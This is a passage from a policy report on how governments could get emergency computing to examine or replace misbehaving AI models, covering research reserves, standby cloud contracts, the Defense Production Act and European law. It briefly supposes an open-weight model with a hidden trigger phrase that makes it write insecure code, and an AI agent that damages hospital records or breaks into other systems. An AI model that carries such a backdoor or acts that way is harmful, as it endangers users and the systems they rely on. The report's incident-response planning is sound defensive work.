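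The participants could not agree on what the reserve was for. Its planners had research in mind, but some emergencies also need operational help, such as planning evacuation routes. Examining an AI model during an incident would be operational work, so the reserve could do it only if its purpose extended beyond research. One participant asked in a note "who decides when to trigger the reserve", nearly three years after the blueprint had assigned that question to the programme office.

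The official summary was more positive. The pilot office belongs to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. NITRD's January 2025 newsletter listed as a finding that the reserve "can work across crises of different scales and functions" (NITRD, 2025). But Cohen and Patel had reported a range of possible roles, and someone still had to choose among them.

### What became of the reserve

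NITRD's staff list from spring 2025 includes a programme manager for the pilot office. NITRD names the office's members as the Army, the Energy Department's Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health, NSF and its own coordination office. Those members do not include the federal disaster agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency or the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. In an AI incident, the office would therefore first have to find the people who need its help.

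The last activity listed on the office's page is a March 2025 workshop called DECIDE. About 60 researchers and officials discussed how computing could support decisions in emergencies, and this time IBM, Microsoft and Google sent staff. The participants concluded that there was "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, according to Arthur, Alexander and colleagues' *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025), so its supporters still regarded it as something to be built.

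They recommended regular exercises, perhaps two a year, and a new coordinating body. They also called for the government to buy some core machines for the reserve, with spare capacity for large emergencies, which would make the reserve partly government-owned. Their suggestion that exercises could test whether the right models and tools are available in time, for deadlines as short as ten minutes or as long as three months, would be especially useful for AI incidents.

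There is no known record that Congress gave the reserve its own budget for computing, or that anyone activated it. The pilot office evidently had enough money for an exercise and a workshop, but the extra 20% of capacity in the blueprint would have cost far more.

Much of the case for the reserve also comes from a small group. Manish Parashar, then at NSF, helped set up the consortium, write the blueprint and organise DECIDE, and was one of Brase's co-authors. Having run a pool, this group knows its problems best and has been frank about them. But nobody outside the group seems to have checked whether a permanent reserve would be worth the money, even for the natural disasters it was designed for.

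### Which AI incidents a pool could help with

The first project began two days after the first proposal, which was remarkably fast for academic computing but would be too slow for investigators who had to examine a misbehaving agent that same evening. A dedicated office could shorten the wait, but not to a few hours if outside scientists still had to read a proposal and a committee still had to find a machine.

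The openness would be harder to fix. Every reviewer would learn that a dangerous model existed and what the government suspected about it. The users would have to publish their results and release their code, and others might learn from them how to make the model misbehave. Many of the machines are also research computers with hundreds of ordinary users, and a company would be reluctant to put its model's weights on them.

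Splitting the work between sites also makes the model's weights easier to steal. If investigators need 320 B200s for repeated test runs, they could use 64 at each of five sites, because each run fits on one eight-chip server. But every site would need its own copy of the weights, so a thief would only have to break into the least secure one. The developer might also have to adapt its software to several kinds of chip. One suitable machine with 320 free accelerators would be much better than a larger number spread across the country.

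A pool would also be a poor replacement for a withdrawn AI service. Supercomputing centres mostly run finite jobs from a queue, while a service for the public has to answer requests as they arrive. The commercial cloud companies in the pool could run such a service, but it would be simpler for the agency to contract with them directly.

Pooling is best suited to incidents involving open-weight models. Suppose somebody discovers that a popular open-weight model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Anyone can already download the model, so hiding it from researchers would achieve little. Forty university teams using pooled supercomputers could test different versions, look for other trigger phrases and publish their findings, and they might well get further than a single government team. The 2020 review process would suit this work with few changes.

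The reserve would also suit research into why the model behaved as it did, in the months after an incident when the urgent danger has passed. Defensive teams could use it to search open-source software for flaws if they were allowed to delay publication until maintainers had fixed them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested allowing such an embargo in its 2021 response.

To run a secret examination, the government would have to drop the proposals and the publication rule but keep the agreements signed in advance. It could choose one or two secure machines, approve a small team and authorise it to start as soon as the oversight body activates the reserve. This arrangement would resemble the proposed CAISI+ and its agreement with the Energy Department more than the COVID-19 consortium. A $2 million programme office could spend its first year obtaining the permissions that NASA and the other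 agencies lack. That would be worth doing even if Congress never paid for the extra chips.

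## Standby contracts with cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out accelerator chips in several ways, some of which would be useful in an AI emergency, but none of their standard products lets a customer claim chips at an unknown date without paying for them in the meantime. A government that wants this right has to negotiate it, as the US military did with airlines. The contract would not be very hard to write, but being sure that the provider will give up the chips when everyone else wants them too is harder. The provider may also be the company whose model caused the incident.

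### What cloud companies already sell

Most customers rent machines on demand, starting them when they need them and paying until they switch them off. The provider doesn't promise that any will be available. Licensing School's *Azure Purchasing Models Licensing Guide* (2026) says that Microsoft makes every increase in use "subject to the availability of resources" and that a customer's quota doesn't guarantee them machines. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instances provisioning models* describes on-demand supply as "best-effort", and Google doesn't offer its B200 servers on demand.

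Google also sells "spot" machines for up to 91% less because it can stop them at any moment to take back the capacity. Investigators could use them for batches of short tests, since an interruption would stop only the tests running at the time. In a shortage, though, they would lose these machines first.

Customers who want more certainty can reserve machines in a particular location. Google Cloud offers "very high assurance" that reserved machines will be available, according to *Choose a reservation type*. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* describes a formal guarantee, and in its worked example a customer who can't start a reserved machine for 55 minutes gets a 10% credit. Both companies charge full price for idle reserved machines, as does Amazon, according to AWS's *Manage and retire EC2 capacity reservations for electronic design automation workloads*. Reserving 1,000 B200s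 would cost as much as the idle reserve described earlier, about $83 million a year.

Nor can customers get the best AI servers this way. Microsoft's list of eligible machines leaves out its ND series, which it builds for large AI jobs, and Google excludes its H200 and B200 servers from reservations that start immediately. For those, the customer has to book a future date or ask Google's sales staff for a contract. (Microsoft also sells something called a "reserved instance", which a hurried official could easily buy by mistake. It is a discount for committing to one or three years and guarantees no capacity.)

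Amazon also lets customers reserve accelerators in blocks, paying for a fixed period that starts between 30 minutes and eight weeks ahead. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* promises "predictable capacity assurance" and allows up to 64 servers per block and 256 per organisation, or 512 and 2,048 accelerators at eight chips per server. Amazon has also sold the blocks in its US government regions since June 2026, according to AWS (2026). Google's version allows up to 80 GPU servers for up to 90 days.

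If Amazon had enough B200s free during an AI incident, a government could use these blocks to rent the 315 needed to look for a one-in-1,000 fault and start within the hour, having paid nothing beforehand. But Amazon guarantees the capacity only after the customer has bought the block. Until then, it offers whatever other customers have left, at a price that depends on supply and demand, as AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains.

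That price can change quickly. Redress Compliance's *AWS raised EC2 Capacity Blocks 15 percent in January 2026* (2026) describes a further 20% increase in July, for a total of 38% in about six months. The firm sells advice on negotiating with Amazon, but ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* also reports a 15% rise for one type of server in Northern California, from $43.26 to $49.75 an hour.

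Amazon's reservations for a future date are better suited to planned work, such as an exercise. According to AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations*, customers must ask at least five days ahead, Amazon usually takes up to five days to decide, and it can refuse.

So an accepted reservation and a purchased block are promises of supply, while on-demand and interruptible machines are not. Amazon's terms forbid a government from offsetting the cost of idle reservations by renting the chips to others until it needs them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such terms, records a ban on resale added in July, alongside a rule against buying blocks through a third party. That rule could make it harder for a central agency to buy for several departments, although AWS lets related accounts share a block. In either case, the government would need its own contract.

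### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The best-known standby contract is the one the US military has with airlines. Airlines that pledge aircraft and crews to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet get the military's ordinary business in return. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) counts about 441 aircraft from 27 carriers, which fly more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo. US Transportation Command, which runs the fleet, was offering no new incentives for the next contract because the work itself seemed to be enough.

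Call-up has three stages, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The first is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, the second for a major war and the third for national mobilisation. The head of Transportation Command activates a stage with the defence secretary's approval and takes only as many aircraft as the crisis requires. The airlines then have 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, to provide aircraft and crews. They still operate the aircraft themselves and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

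The military has rarely used this power. It activated the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. It usually asks for volunteers first. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it gave the airlines a classified briefing, and five companies volunteered. They typically flew five or six freighters a day to Poland, so the military did not need to activate the fleet. David Atkinson, the programme's manager, calls activation "something we try to avoid", because it hurts the airlines' other business.

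The airlines worry about this too. Nguyen, an Air Force lawyer, writes in *The Case for CASR* that the Gulf War activation threatened the profitable summer travel season. The article, which is about extending the airline reserve model to satellites, also describes reserve programmes whose problems took decades to solve or whose solutions nobody has tested.

Asking cloud companies to volunteer first would probably work in an AI incident as well. In 2020, cloud companies lent machines to COVID-19 researchers within days and free of charge. The government would need the contract if volunteers were too few or too slow, or if the provider had a reason to refuse.

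The reward may work less well for cloud providers. Military charters are a large part of some airlines' business, but governments are small customers of the AI industry. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that five big technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Congress gave the National AI Research Resource $30 million. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since governments also buy a great deal of ordinary cloud storage and software, and Amazon's planned $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud suggests that it values the business. A government could therefore copy the air fleet directly by giving its ordinary cloud contracts only to companies that accept standby terms.

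### Satellites and the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve

The US Space Force has been trying to build a similar reserve of commercial satellite services, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR), since 2022, and its slow progress is a warning. It signed the first contracts in March 2025. Breaking Defense's *First Space Force civil reserve 'pilot' contracts* reports that four companies shared $1.1 million for three months of tracking objects in orbit. That averages about $92,000 a month per company, so the pilot tested procedures rather than creating a serious reserve.

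The companies supplied a peacetime level of service, and the contracts included a "pre-negotiated, pre-priced surge", so officials would know in advance what extra service would cost. The office left out the harder questions, which it had not settled: when military users would get priority, whether the Pentagon could order a company to stop serving other customers, and who would pay if an enemy damaged a satellite.

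*Space Systems Command's CASR Conducts Second Wargame* (Sodders) describes a July 2025 exercise involving officials and companies. One scenario used data from a communications satellite that broke into at least 20 pieces in 2024. The participants concluded that CASR needed clear triggers for activation, strong incentives for companies and a mix of suppliers with no single point of failure.

Barbara Golf, the Space Force official who opened the game, asked how much capacity each kind of emergency would need and which amounts the government should price beforehand. She also asked how priority use differs from exclusive use: "For exclusive support, does that mean I buy your company?" Golf said that an emergency that became permanent would no longer be a job for the reserve. These points apply almost unchanged to computing.

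The Space Force planned to move beyond the pilot in 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*, it requested $7.5 million for contracts with up to ten companies and aimed to award them by the end of the year. Even on that schedule, the first contracts after the pilot would come four years after the idea. The questions about damaged satellites and refusing other customers remained open, and the programme office expected to need help from Congress with them. Some companies objected that an order to cut off customers could break their existing contracts, and a cloud company would raise the same objection.

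### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union's programme is the closest existing one to what an AI incident would require, because it covers civilian digital emergencies, but it provides people rather than machines. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, hires private companies in advance to help after major cyberattacks, according to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. National authorities, EU institutions and some associated countries can ask for help.

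The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a budget of €36 million, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). ENISA announced that one contract, which covers only EU institutions, is worth at most €1.2 million over three years. The reserve was expected to be fully operational at the end of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*. The reserve is too new to have much of a record, so it is more useful as an example of contract design than as evidence that such contracts work.

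Its best feature is that if there are too few attacks to use all the services, ENISA can convert the rest into preparation, such as work on preventing incidents. The government still gets something for its money after a quiet year, and the experts get to know the organisations they might later have to help.

A computing contract could do the same. Suppose the retainer includes 100,000 chip-hours a year, worth about $950,000 at the late-November price for B200s. That would cover almost two searches for a one-in-1,000 fault. In a year without incidents, the government could use the hours for about 18 smaller examinations of new models for faults that occur once in 100 runs. The provider could schedule these for quiet periods, which would make them cheaper to supply than emergency hours. However, the contract should treat the hours as a credit, not a limit, so that a government that used them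 up in November could still get computing for an incident in December.

### Two proposals to apply the air-fleet model to chips

In 2026, Katherine Carroll and Andreas Theodoropoulos each proposed an air-fleet model for AI chips, with war in mind. Carroll's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, published in The Hill in April, starts from the need to retrain military models as a conflict changes. Retraining can take thousands of GPUs, more than the military may have in its classified data centres.

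Carroll argues against stockpiling more chips because they might sit idle between crises, the government would be competing with commercial buyers for scarce supplies, and the stockpile might still be too small for a war with China. Carroll would rather let the military run secret work in commercial data centres during defined emergencies, with software controls instead of physical separation. Carroll admits that these controls are not foolproof, but retraining a model in days instead of weeks might be worth the risk.

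Theodoropoulos, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, argued for a Strategic Compute Reserve in August. The Pentagon had already asked for nearly $30 billion for 2027 to turn its scattered groups of GPUs into a single system, but Theodoropoulos argues that a war with China would need far more computing than anyone has planned for. The proposal requires securing commercial data centres in peacetime. This is more cautious than relying on software controls that researchers are still improving, and probably a better choice for anyone who has to store a dangerous model's weights.

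In an AI incident, the government would need fewer chips, mostly to run models rather than retrain them, and much of the work would not be secret. Carroll's objection to stockpiling is also weaker in this case. By Carroll's figure, companies invested an estimated $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025, so a government renting 512 B200s for $43 million a year could not noticeably raise the price for everyone else. The objection still holds against a reserve of 100,000 chips.

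Deciding when to activate the contract would be harder than in a war. Ministers know when their country is at war, whereas an AI incident may start as a suspicion that a model behaved oddly on someone's server. If the contract applies only to a declared emergency, investigators may have to wait for proof that they could get only by running the model. Demand would also be a bigger problem, because if a popular model were withdrawn, thousands of companies would be looking for capacity in the same week as the government.

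Finally, the air fleet assumes that the airlines and the military are on the same side. A cloud company may be under investigation.

### What the contract should contain

The following terms are one way to write a standby contract for a medium-sized country. The quantities come from the earlier estimates for examining a model.

| Term | Possible draft |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Stage 1: 8 accelerators. Stage 2: 320. Stage 3: 3,200. |
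| Chip type | B200s or better. The provider moves to each new generation within a year of its release. |
| Delivery time | One hour for stage 1, 24 hours for stage 2 and 72 hours for stage 3. |
| Retainer | A fixed yearly fee that includes some chip-hours for testing. |
| Surge price | An agreed hourly price or a published rental index, whichever is lower. |
| Trigger | The head of the government's AI testing body can start stages 1 and 2. A minister must approve stage 3. |
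| Duration | 30 days. The government can extend this twice. |
| Drills | Two a year without warning, at least one of them at stage 2. |
| Penalties | The provider refunds the year's retainer and pays any extra cost of renting chips elsewhere. |
| Displaced work | The provider's own research stops first, then interruptible customers. Hospitals and emergency services are exempt. |

Eight accelerators can hold a trillion-parameter model, which is enough for investigators to begin. With 320, rented for about $512,000, they could find a one-in-1,000 fault within a week. Stage 3 would cost about $22 million a month and would let them look for a one-in-10,000 fault or replace a service several times the size of Maven on its busiest day. The lower stages are cheap enough that an official should be able to start them on a suspicion, without calling a cabinet meeting.

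The delivery clause should count the chips as delivered only when the government's team has loaded an agreed test model and received answers from it. Otherwise, a provider could meet the deadline with 320 chips that are spread across several data centres, lack the right software or have no engineer who understands them. The same test is also the simplest pass mark for a drill. Nguyen notes that the US government struggled to find enough crew for its reserve ships during the Gulf War, so the contract should specify the engineers' duties as well as the chips.

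Amazon raised its prices twice in 2026, which suggests that a price tied only to the market would be risky. Paying the lower of a fixed price and an index would fully protect the government from price increases, but providers will ask for a higher retainer in return. Following the index up to a ceiling would be a cheaper compromise.

The 30-day limit addresses Golf's question about emergencies that never end. After three 30-day periods, the government should have to sign an ordinary contract, because other customers cannot wait forever. This would matter especially for a replaced service, which could need capacity for a year or more after a data centre is lost.

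Airlines can turn down a mission that is too risky, and a cloud company would surely want the same right. It might reasonably object if the government wanted to load an agent known for breaking into other systems. The two sides should agree in advance on how to isolate such an agent and test the isolation in a drill, so that the company doesn't raise the objection for the first time during an incident.

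### When every chip is in use

Even under a standby contract, a provider can't supply chips it doesn't have. CNAS argued in May 2026 that AI chip production, more than electricity, had become the main limit on new computing capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, had sold all its capacity for its newest process through 2028. New factories take two to four years to build. Memory chips were also in short supply, and the head of SK Hynix, which makes them, thought the shortage could last until 2030.

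The shortage affected the cloud companies. Amazon's chief executive said the company could grow faster with more supply, Google's said his company was "supply constrained", and Microsoft's finance chief said demand had again exceeded supply. CNAS expected supply to remain tight until at least the end of 2026. Rental prices support that forecast for the first part of the year. An index from the data company Silicon Data rose from about $4.40 an hour for a B200 in January to $5.04 in mid-March. The $9.52 recorded in late November is much higher, but it is an implied price from another source. The reports of unsold servers late in the year are evidence against the forecast.

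However, none of these executives said that their data centres had no room. They were mostly describing how fast they could expand, whereas a standby contract needs only chips that are already installed. Those chips may be fully booked, just as an airline's aircraft are busy when the military calls for them. Another customer will then have to wait, and the contract can settle in advance which one.

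The best first source of standby capacity is the computing that providers use for their own research. Large AI companies use many chips for experiments and training runs, which can stop for a week without harming any customer. OpenAI's president told an interviewer that dividing these chips between teams caused the company's most intense internal discussions. Its staff would therefore dislike losing some, but the company clearly has the power to reassign them. Companies can also free capacity by slowing or limiting their services. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude use at peak hours because of high demand.

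The provider would next take chips from interruptible customers, who have already agreed that it can stop their work. In a shortage there could be few or no such customers, because a provider that can sell every chip at full price has little reason to discount any. A government could prevent this by paying the provider to keep at least 320 suitable chips on interruptible work throughout the year. The retainer would cover those customers' discount, which costs less than paying for idle chips.

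Even so, the provider might prefer to break the contract. Suppose that during an incident other customers offer twice the agreed price for the 3,200 chips in stage 3. By refusing the government, the provider would earn an extra $22 million in a month, while a 10% credit like the one in Microsoft's example would cost it only about $2.2 million. If the provider had to pay the government's extra cost of renting elsewhere, the gain would disappear. In case there are no chips elsewhere to rent, the contract also needs a fixed penalty, large enough that the provider would rather disappoint a few customers than pay it.

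A less obvious danger is that the provider could promise the same chips to many governments. This would keep retainers low and be sensible for local incidents, which are unlikely to happen everywhere at once. But a fault in a model used worldwide would trigger all the contracts on the same day. Ten governments with this contract would call on 32,000 chips, about a third of the number planned for one European gigafactory. Given enough warning, a large provider could supply that many, but a small one could not. Governments should ask each provider to disclose its total standby promises and limit them to a share of its fleet. They could also split the capacity between providers, as the CASR wargame recommended.

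If standby contracts failed, laws that let the government put its own orders first, such as the Defense Production Act in the United States, could help. But they couldn't increase the supply of chips overnight, so other customers would still have to give up chips they were using.

### When the provider is part of the incident

Many of the companies best able to supply emergency compute have a stake in the models that might cause the emergency. Google sells cloud capacity and develops the Gemini models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. OpenAI has also considered selling computing capacity. Lehane offered OpenAI's help at the end of his letter asking Congress for strategic compute.

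Suppose a Gemini agent damaged a hospital's records and the government examined the agent on Google's machines. Google would probably not tamper with the results, because the legal consequences of being caught would be severe. But it could delay the examination by disputing whether the contract covered the work, or infer what the investigators suspected from how they used the machines. If the investigators cleared the model, the public would have some reason to doubt their finding.

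The simplest remedy is to sign contracts with two unrelated providers and exclude any provider that developed the model or owns a significant share of the developer. ENISA already limits the EU's cybersecurity reserve to companies that have passed an assessment of who controls them, though the purpose is to detect foreign control rather than conflicts of interest. A government could add questions about investments in AI developers and about large customers. Some specialist cloud companies develop no leading models but depend so heavily on renting chips to AI developers that they might be reluctant to upset one.

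Technical measures would help if the government had to use a provider with a conflict of interest. Some accelerators can keep data encrypted while they work on it, which makes it harder for the provider's staff to read the tests. The government can hold the encryption keys and send its records to a separate system as the tests run. None of this would stop the provider from switching the machines off, so the contract should forbid shutdowns without notice and allow an independent observer into the data centre.

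Excluding the provider is hardest when a model depends on that provider's hardware. Google runs Gemini on chips it designs, and most of them are in its own data centres. A rival's Nvidia chips would be useful only if Google had already prepared its software to run on them, as part of the yearly tests suggested earlier. Alternatively, governments could arrange for a neutral operator to keep a few servers with Google's chips.

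A small government facility like the proposed CAISI+ would avoid most of these conflicts in the first examination, provided the developer's software ran on its chips. The standby contracts could then supply the larger number of chips needed for defence and replacement, where the provider has less to hide and a second provider can more easily take over.

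## Legal powers to put government first in the queue

A government that has no standby contract, or whose provider can't serve everyone, may still be able to order a company to serve it first. American agencies do this routinely for military goods under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and the same power probably covers rented chips. The European Union's new emergency law mostly does not cover cloud computing. Britain's emergency law could cover it, but no government has used that law.

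### How a priority-rated order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put contracts for national defence ahead of their other work. An agency uses this power by putting a priority rating on an ordinary purchase order. According to FEMA, the US disaster agency, the company must accept this rated order if it normally sells the material or service and can meet the delivery terms, and must then reschedule unrated orders as far as necessary. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) adds that the duty holds even if the company lets down customers who ordered earlier.

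"National defence" is a broad term here. Congress widened it in 2003 to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure (Joel Dodge, *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, 2024), and it also covers preparing for civilian emergencies. A model breaking into water utilities would easily qualify, but a benefits chatbot giving wrong answers might not. Suppliers normally have days to accept or reject a rated order, but the regulations let the agency set a six-hour deadline when a disaster or accident has already happened.

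Orders can carry one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. According to *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, DX orders come first, followed by DO orders, which all rank equally, and then unrated orders. The Pentagon rates most of its contracts DO. A civilian agency's DO order for chips could therefore go ahead of a film studio's unrated order, but it could not displace a DO order that the provider had already accepted from the military.

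Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, according to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system. Renting out chips in a data centre should therefore count, although there is no well-known case of an agency using a rated order to clear a cloud company's machines in an emergency. Amazon rents out B200s every day, so it could hardly deny selling this service. But a company that keeps its chips for its own research could argue that it doesn't rent them out, and a developer that sells answers from a closed model could argue that it doesn't sell the weights. A rated order is therefore a much better way to get chips than to get the model that investigators want to examine.

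The government also has a stronger power, allocation, which it has hardly used since the Cold War. One kind of allocation order, a "set-aside", requires a company to keep capacity free for rated orders it has not yet received. A set-aside for chips would work like a compulsory standby contract, except that the government would not pay a retainer.

The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the wording of the Defense Production Act ties them to control of the civilian market. An order for 320 chips would be far too small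 to count as such control, though setting aside a tenth of every cloud company's accelerators might.

The government pays the normal price, because a company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The company can also refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms. A week with 320 B200s would therefore cost about the same $512,000 as under the standby contract, but the government would owe no retainer in years when it didn't need them. The provider gets no extra money for displacing other customers, but the Act bars claims for damages against a company for obeying an order. A displaced customer could therefore leave but could not win compensation in an American court.

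The penalties are weak. A company that deliberately disobeys faces a fine of at most $10,000, while a provider might gain $22 million by selling 3,200 chips to higher bidders for a month. The threat of up to a year in prison would worry its managers more. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

These powers depend on a law that keeps expiring. Most of the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, which left the power to issue ratings "in limbo", according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. Congress revived it that November. In September 2026 a stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December. At the start of December 2026 the Act was still in force, but it was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again. The protection from damages is one of the few parts with no expiry date, according to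 the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a company that obeyed a valid order should not lose that protection if most of the Act later lapsed.

### Dodge's public cloud

Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed using the Act to build a public cloud if Congress would not fund one in the usual way. Title III lets the president buy resources essential to national defence. Purchases above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, but the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency or by determining that there is a severe shortfall. The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, which received $588 million for 2024. By Dodge's estimate, the fund could pay for thousands of H100 chips, and Title I would put the government ahead of the chipmakers' other customers.

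Dodge's proposal would give the government a place in the factory's queue for new chips. A rated order to Nvidia would bring those chips sooner, but the government would still need a data centre to put them in, and building one takes 18 months or more. A rated order to a cloud company would give the government the use of chips that are already running, so only that order could help in the week of an incident. The delay is not a flaw in the proposal, since Dodge wanted more competition among cloud companies and more public research, but it makes the proposal unsuitable as an emergency plan.

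In late 2026 the administration was also using the Act mainly to pay for new capacity, mostly in energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that it was spending a $1 billion appropriation, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. More electricity might eventually help data centres, but it would not free any chips during an emergency.

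### European and British law

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a response to the shortages and border closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, has applied since 29 May 2026. Once member states' governments declare an emergency through the Council of the EU, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company can decline if it gives reasons. If it accepts, the order becomes binding, and the company gets some protection against claims from customers whose orders it fails to meet as a result.

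Cloud computing is mostly outside these powers. The Council could list it as a crisis-relevant service, and the Commission could then ask providers how much capacity they had or help member states buy it jointly, but it could not send them priority requests for computing time, because those cover only goods. Accelerators are goods, but the law excludes semiconductors because the EU Chips Act has its own crisis rules. Those rules can make certain chip factories in Europe, mainly subsidised ones, take priority orders, but they don't give governments access to accelerators already installed in European data centres. The EU therefore has a firmer claim on its share of the EuroHPC supercomputers than on any commercial cloud.

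Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further. In an emergency, it lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning property with or without compensation. The definition of an emergency includes serious damage to human welfare from disrupted communications, energy, money or health services, so a large AI incident could qualify. The government could then, for example, order a data centre near London to hand over 3,000 chips and provide the staff to keep them running.

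The safeguards are strict. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. They must be proportionate, and the government has to show that existing law would be too slow or too weak. Ministers did not use these powers even during the pandemic. A minister who wanted to use them to examine a single misbehaving model would probably struggle to show that milder measures would not be enough.

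### Informal priority and the Mythos dispute

Governments can also get priority by asking for it. In April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, which roughly 50 already had. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, and Bloomberg attributed it to an anonymous administration official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The administration was worried about misuse, and it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without harming the government's own use of the model, including the NSA's.

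The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Journal, also reports that the AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but that capacity would take time to arrive. Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

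None of these accounts gives figures for Anthropic's spare capacity, but the added demand can be roughly estimated. If Mythos used chips at the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, 70 companies running one agent each around the clock would need about 80 B200s, or about 8,000 if each ran 100 agents. Either side could therefore have been right, depending on how heavily the newcomers used the model. Anthropic's peak-hour limits in March make the officials' worry believable, but they also show that the company could ration ordinary customers to protect important ones.

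The objection was a clumsy way to protect the NSA's capacity. A rated order would have put the agency first and left the rest to others, whereas keeping 70 companies out would deny them the model even when chips were idle. The objection makes more sense as a security measure, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Because the officials gave both reasons together, and mostly anonymously, outsiders could not tell which mattered more. Any delay was short, as Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

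Companies have some legal protection when they comply with such requests. In 1976 an American appeals court accepted that informal government pressure during the Vietnam War could excuse McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late to Eastern Air Lines.

### Foreign providers and displaced customers

Most governments depend on cloud companies based in another country, usually the United States. A French order, for example, could bind a company's French subsidiary and its machines in France. But staff abroad may run the software that controls those machines, and the weights of a closed model may never have been stored in France. If the government seized a data centre, it might find that nobody there could operate the chips.

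American orders could also take capacity away from allies. A foreign government's standby contract would ordinarily be an unrated order, whatever its terms. If that government and a US agency with a rated order both wanted the same chips in Virginia, the provider would have to serve the agency first, and the Act would protect the provider if the foreign government sued for damages in an American court. The foreign government could reduce this risk by contracting for chips in its own country, and reduce it further by using a provider with no American parent.

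An ally could also ask Washington to give its order a priority rating. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the system can support military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The ally would be wise to agree on this with Washington beforehand, because in a worldwide incident it would compete with American agencies for the same chips.

In the United States, a rated order does not specify which unrated customers lose service, so the provider might drop whichever customers pay least. Dodge accepts that government purchases could displace important private uses, and cites a federal audit report's warning that defence orders may come at the expense of a company making lifesaving medical equipment. A manufacturer's wait for a part might not affect patients for weeks, but a hospital could lose a cloud service the same afternoon. The agency should therefore name the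 customers the provider must keep serving, as the draft standby contract does.

Officials who have never used these powers will also be slow. The six-hour deadline starts only when the order arrives. Before that, somebody has to decide that the response counts as national defence, find an official authorised to issue a rating and specify the right chips. The law was already old when COVID-19 arrived, yet some members of Congress urged the Trump administration to use it faster, according to the Congressional Research Service. The tabletop exercise for the pooled reserve found that agencies would have more trouble with missing legal authority than with technology.

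CAISI has an advantage because it belongs to the same department as the office that runs the priority system. The two could draft an order for 320 chips now and practise sending it. They could also ask the Department of Homeland Security, which approves civilian emergency programmes for priority ratings, to approve AI incident response in advance.

### The risk of abuse

A government that can decide who gets computing also has power over the people who use it to work and speak. It could claim an emergency to cut off a newspaper's AI service or to punish a company that had annoyed it.

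The Pentagon gave critics a good example in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its models on the military's terms. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Congress had not passed the law to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen the supply chain designation instead.

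*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the threat was lawful depends on what the Pentagon was demanding. A demand for the model Anthropic already sold, only sooner than other customers, would have been close to an ordinary rated order. A version without the company's restrictions looks more like a product that Anthropic did not sell. The same distinction would matter in an AI incident if investigators demanded a model with its safeguards removed.

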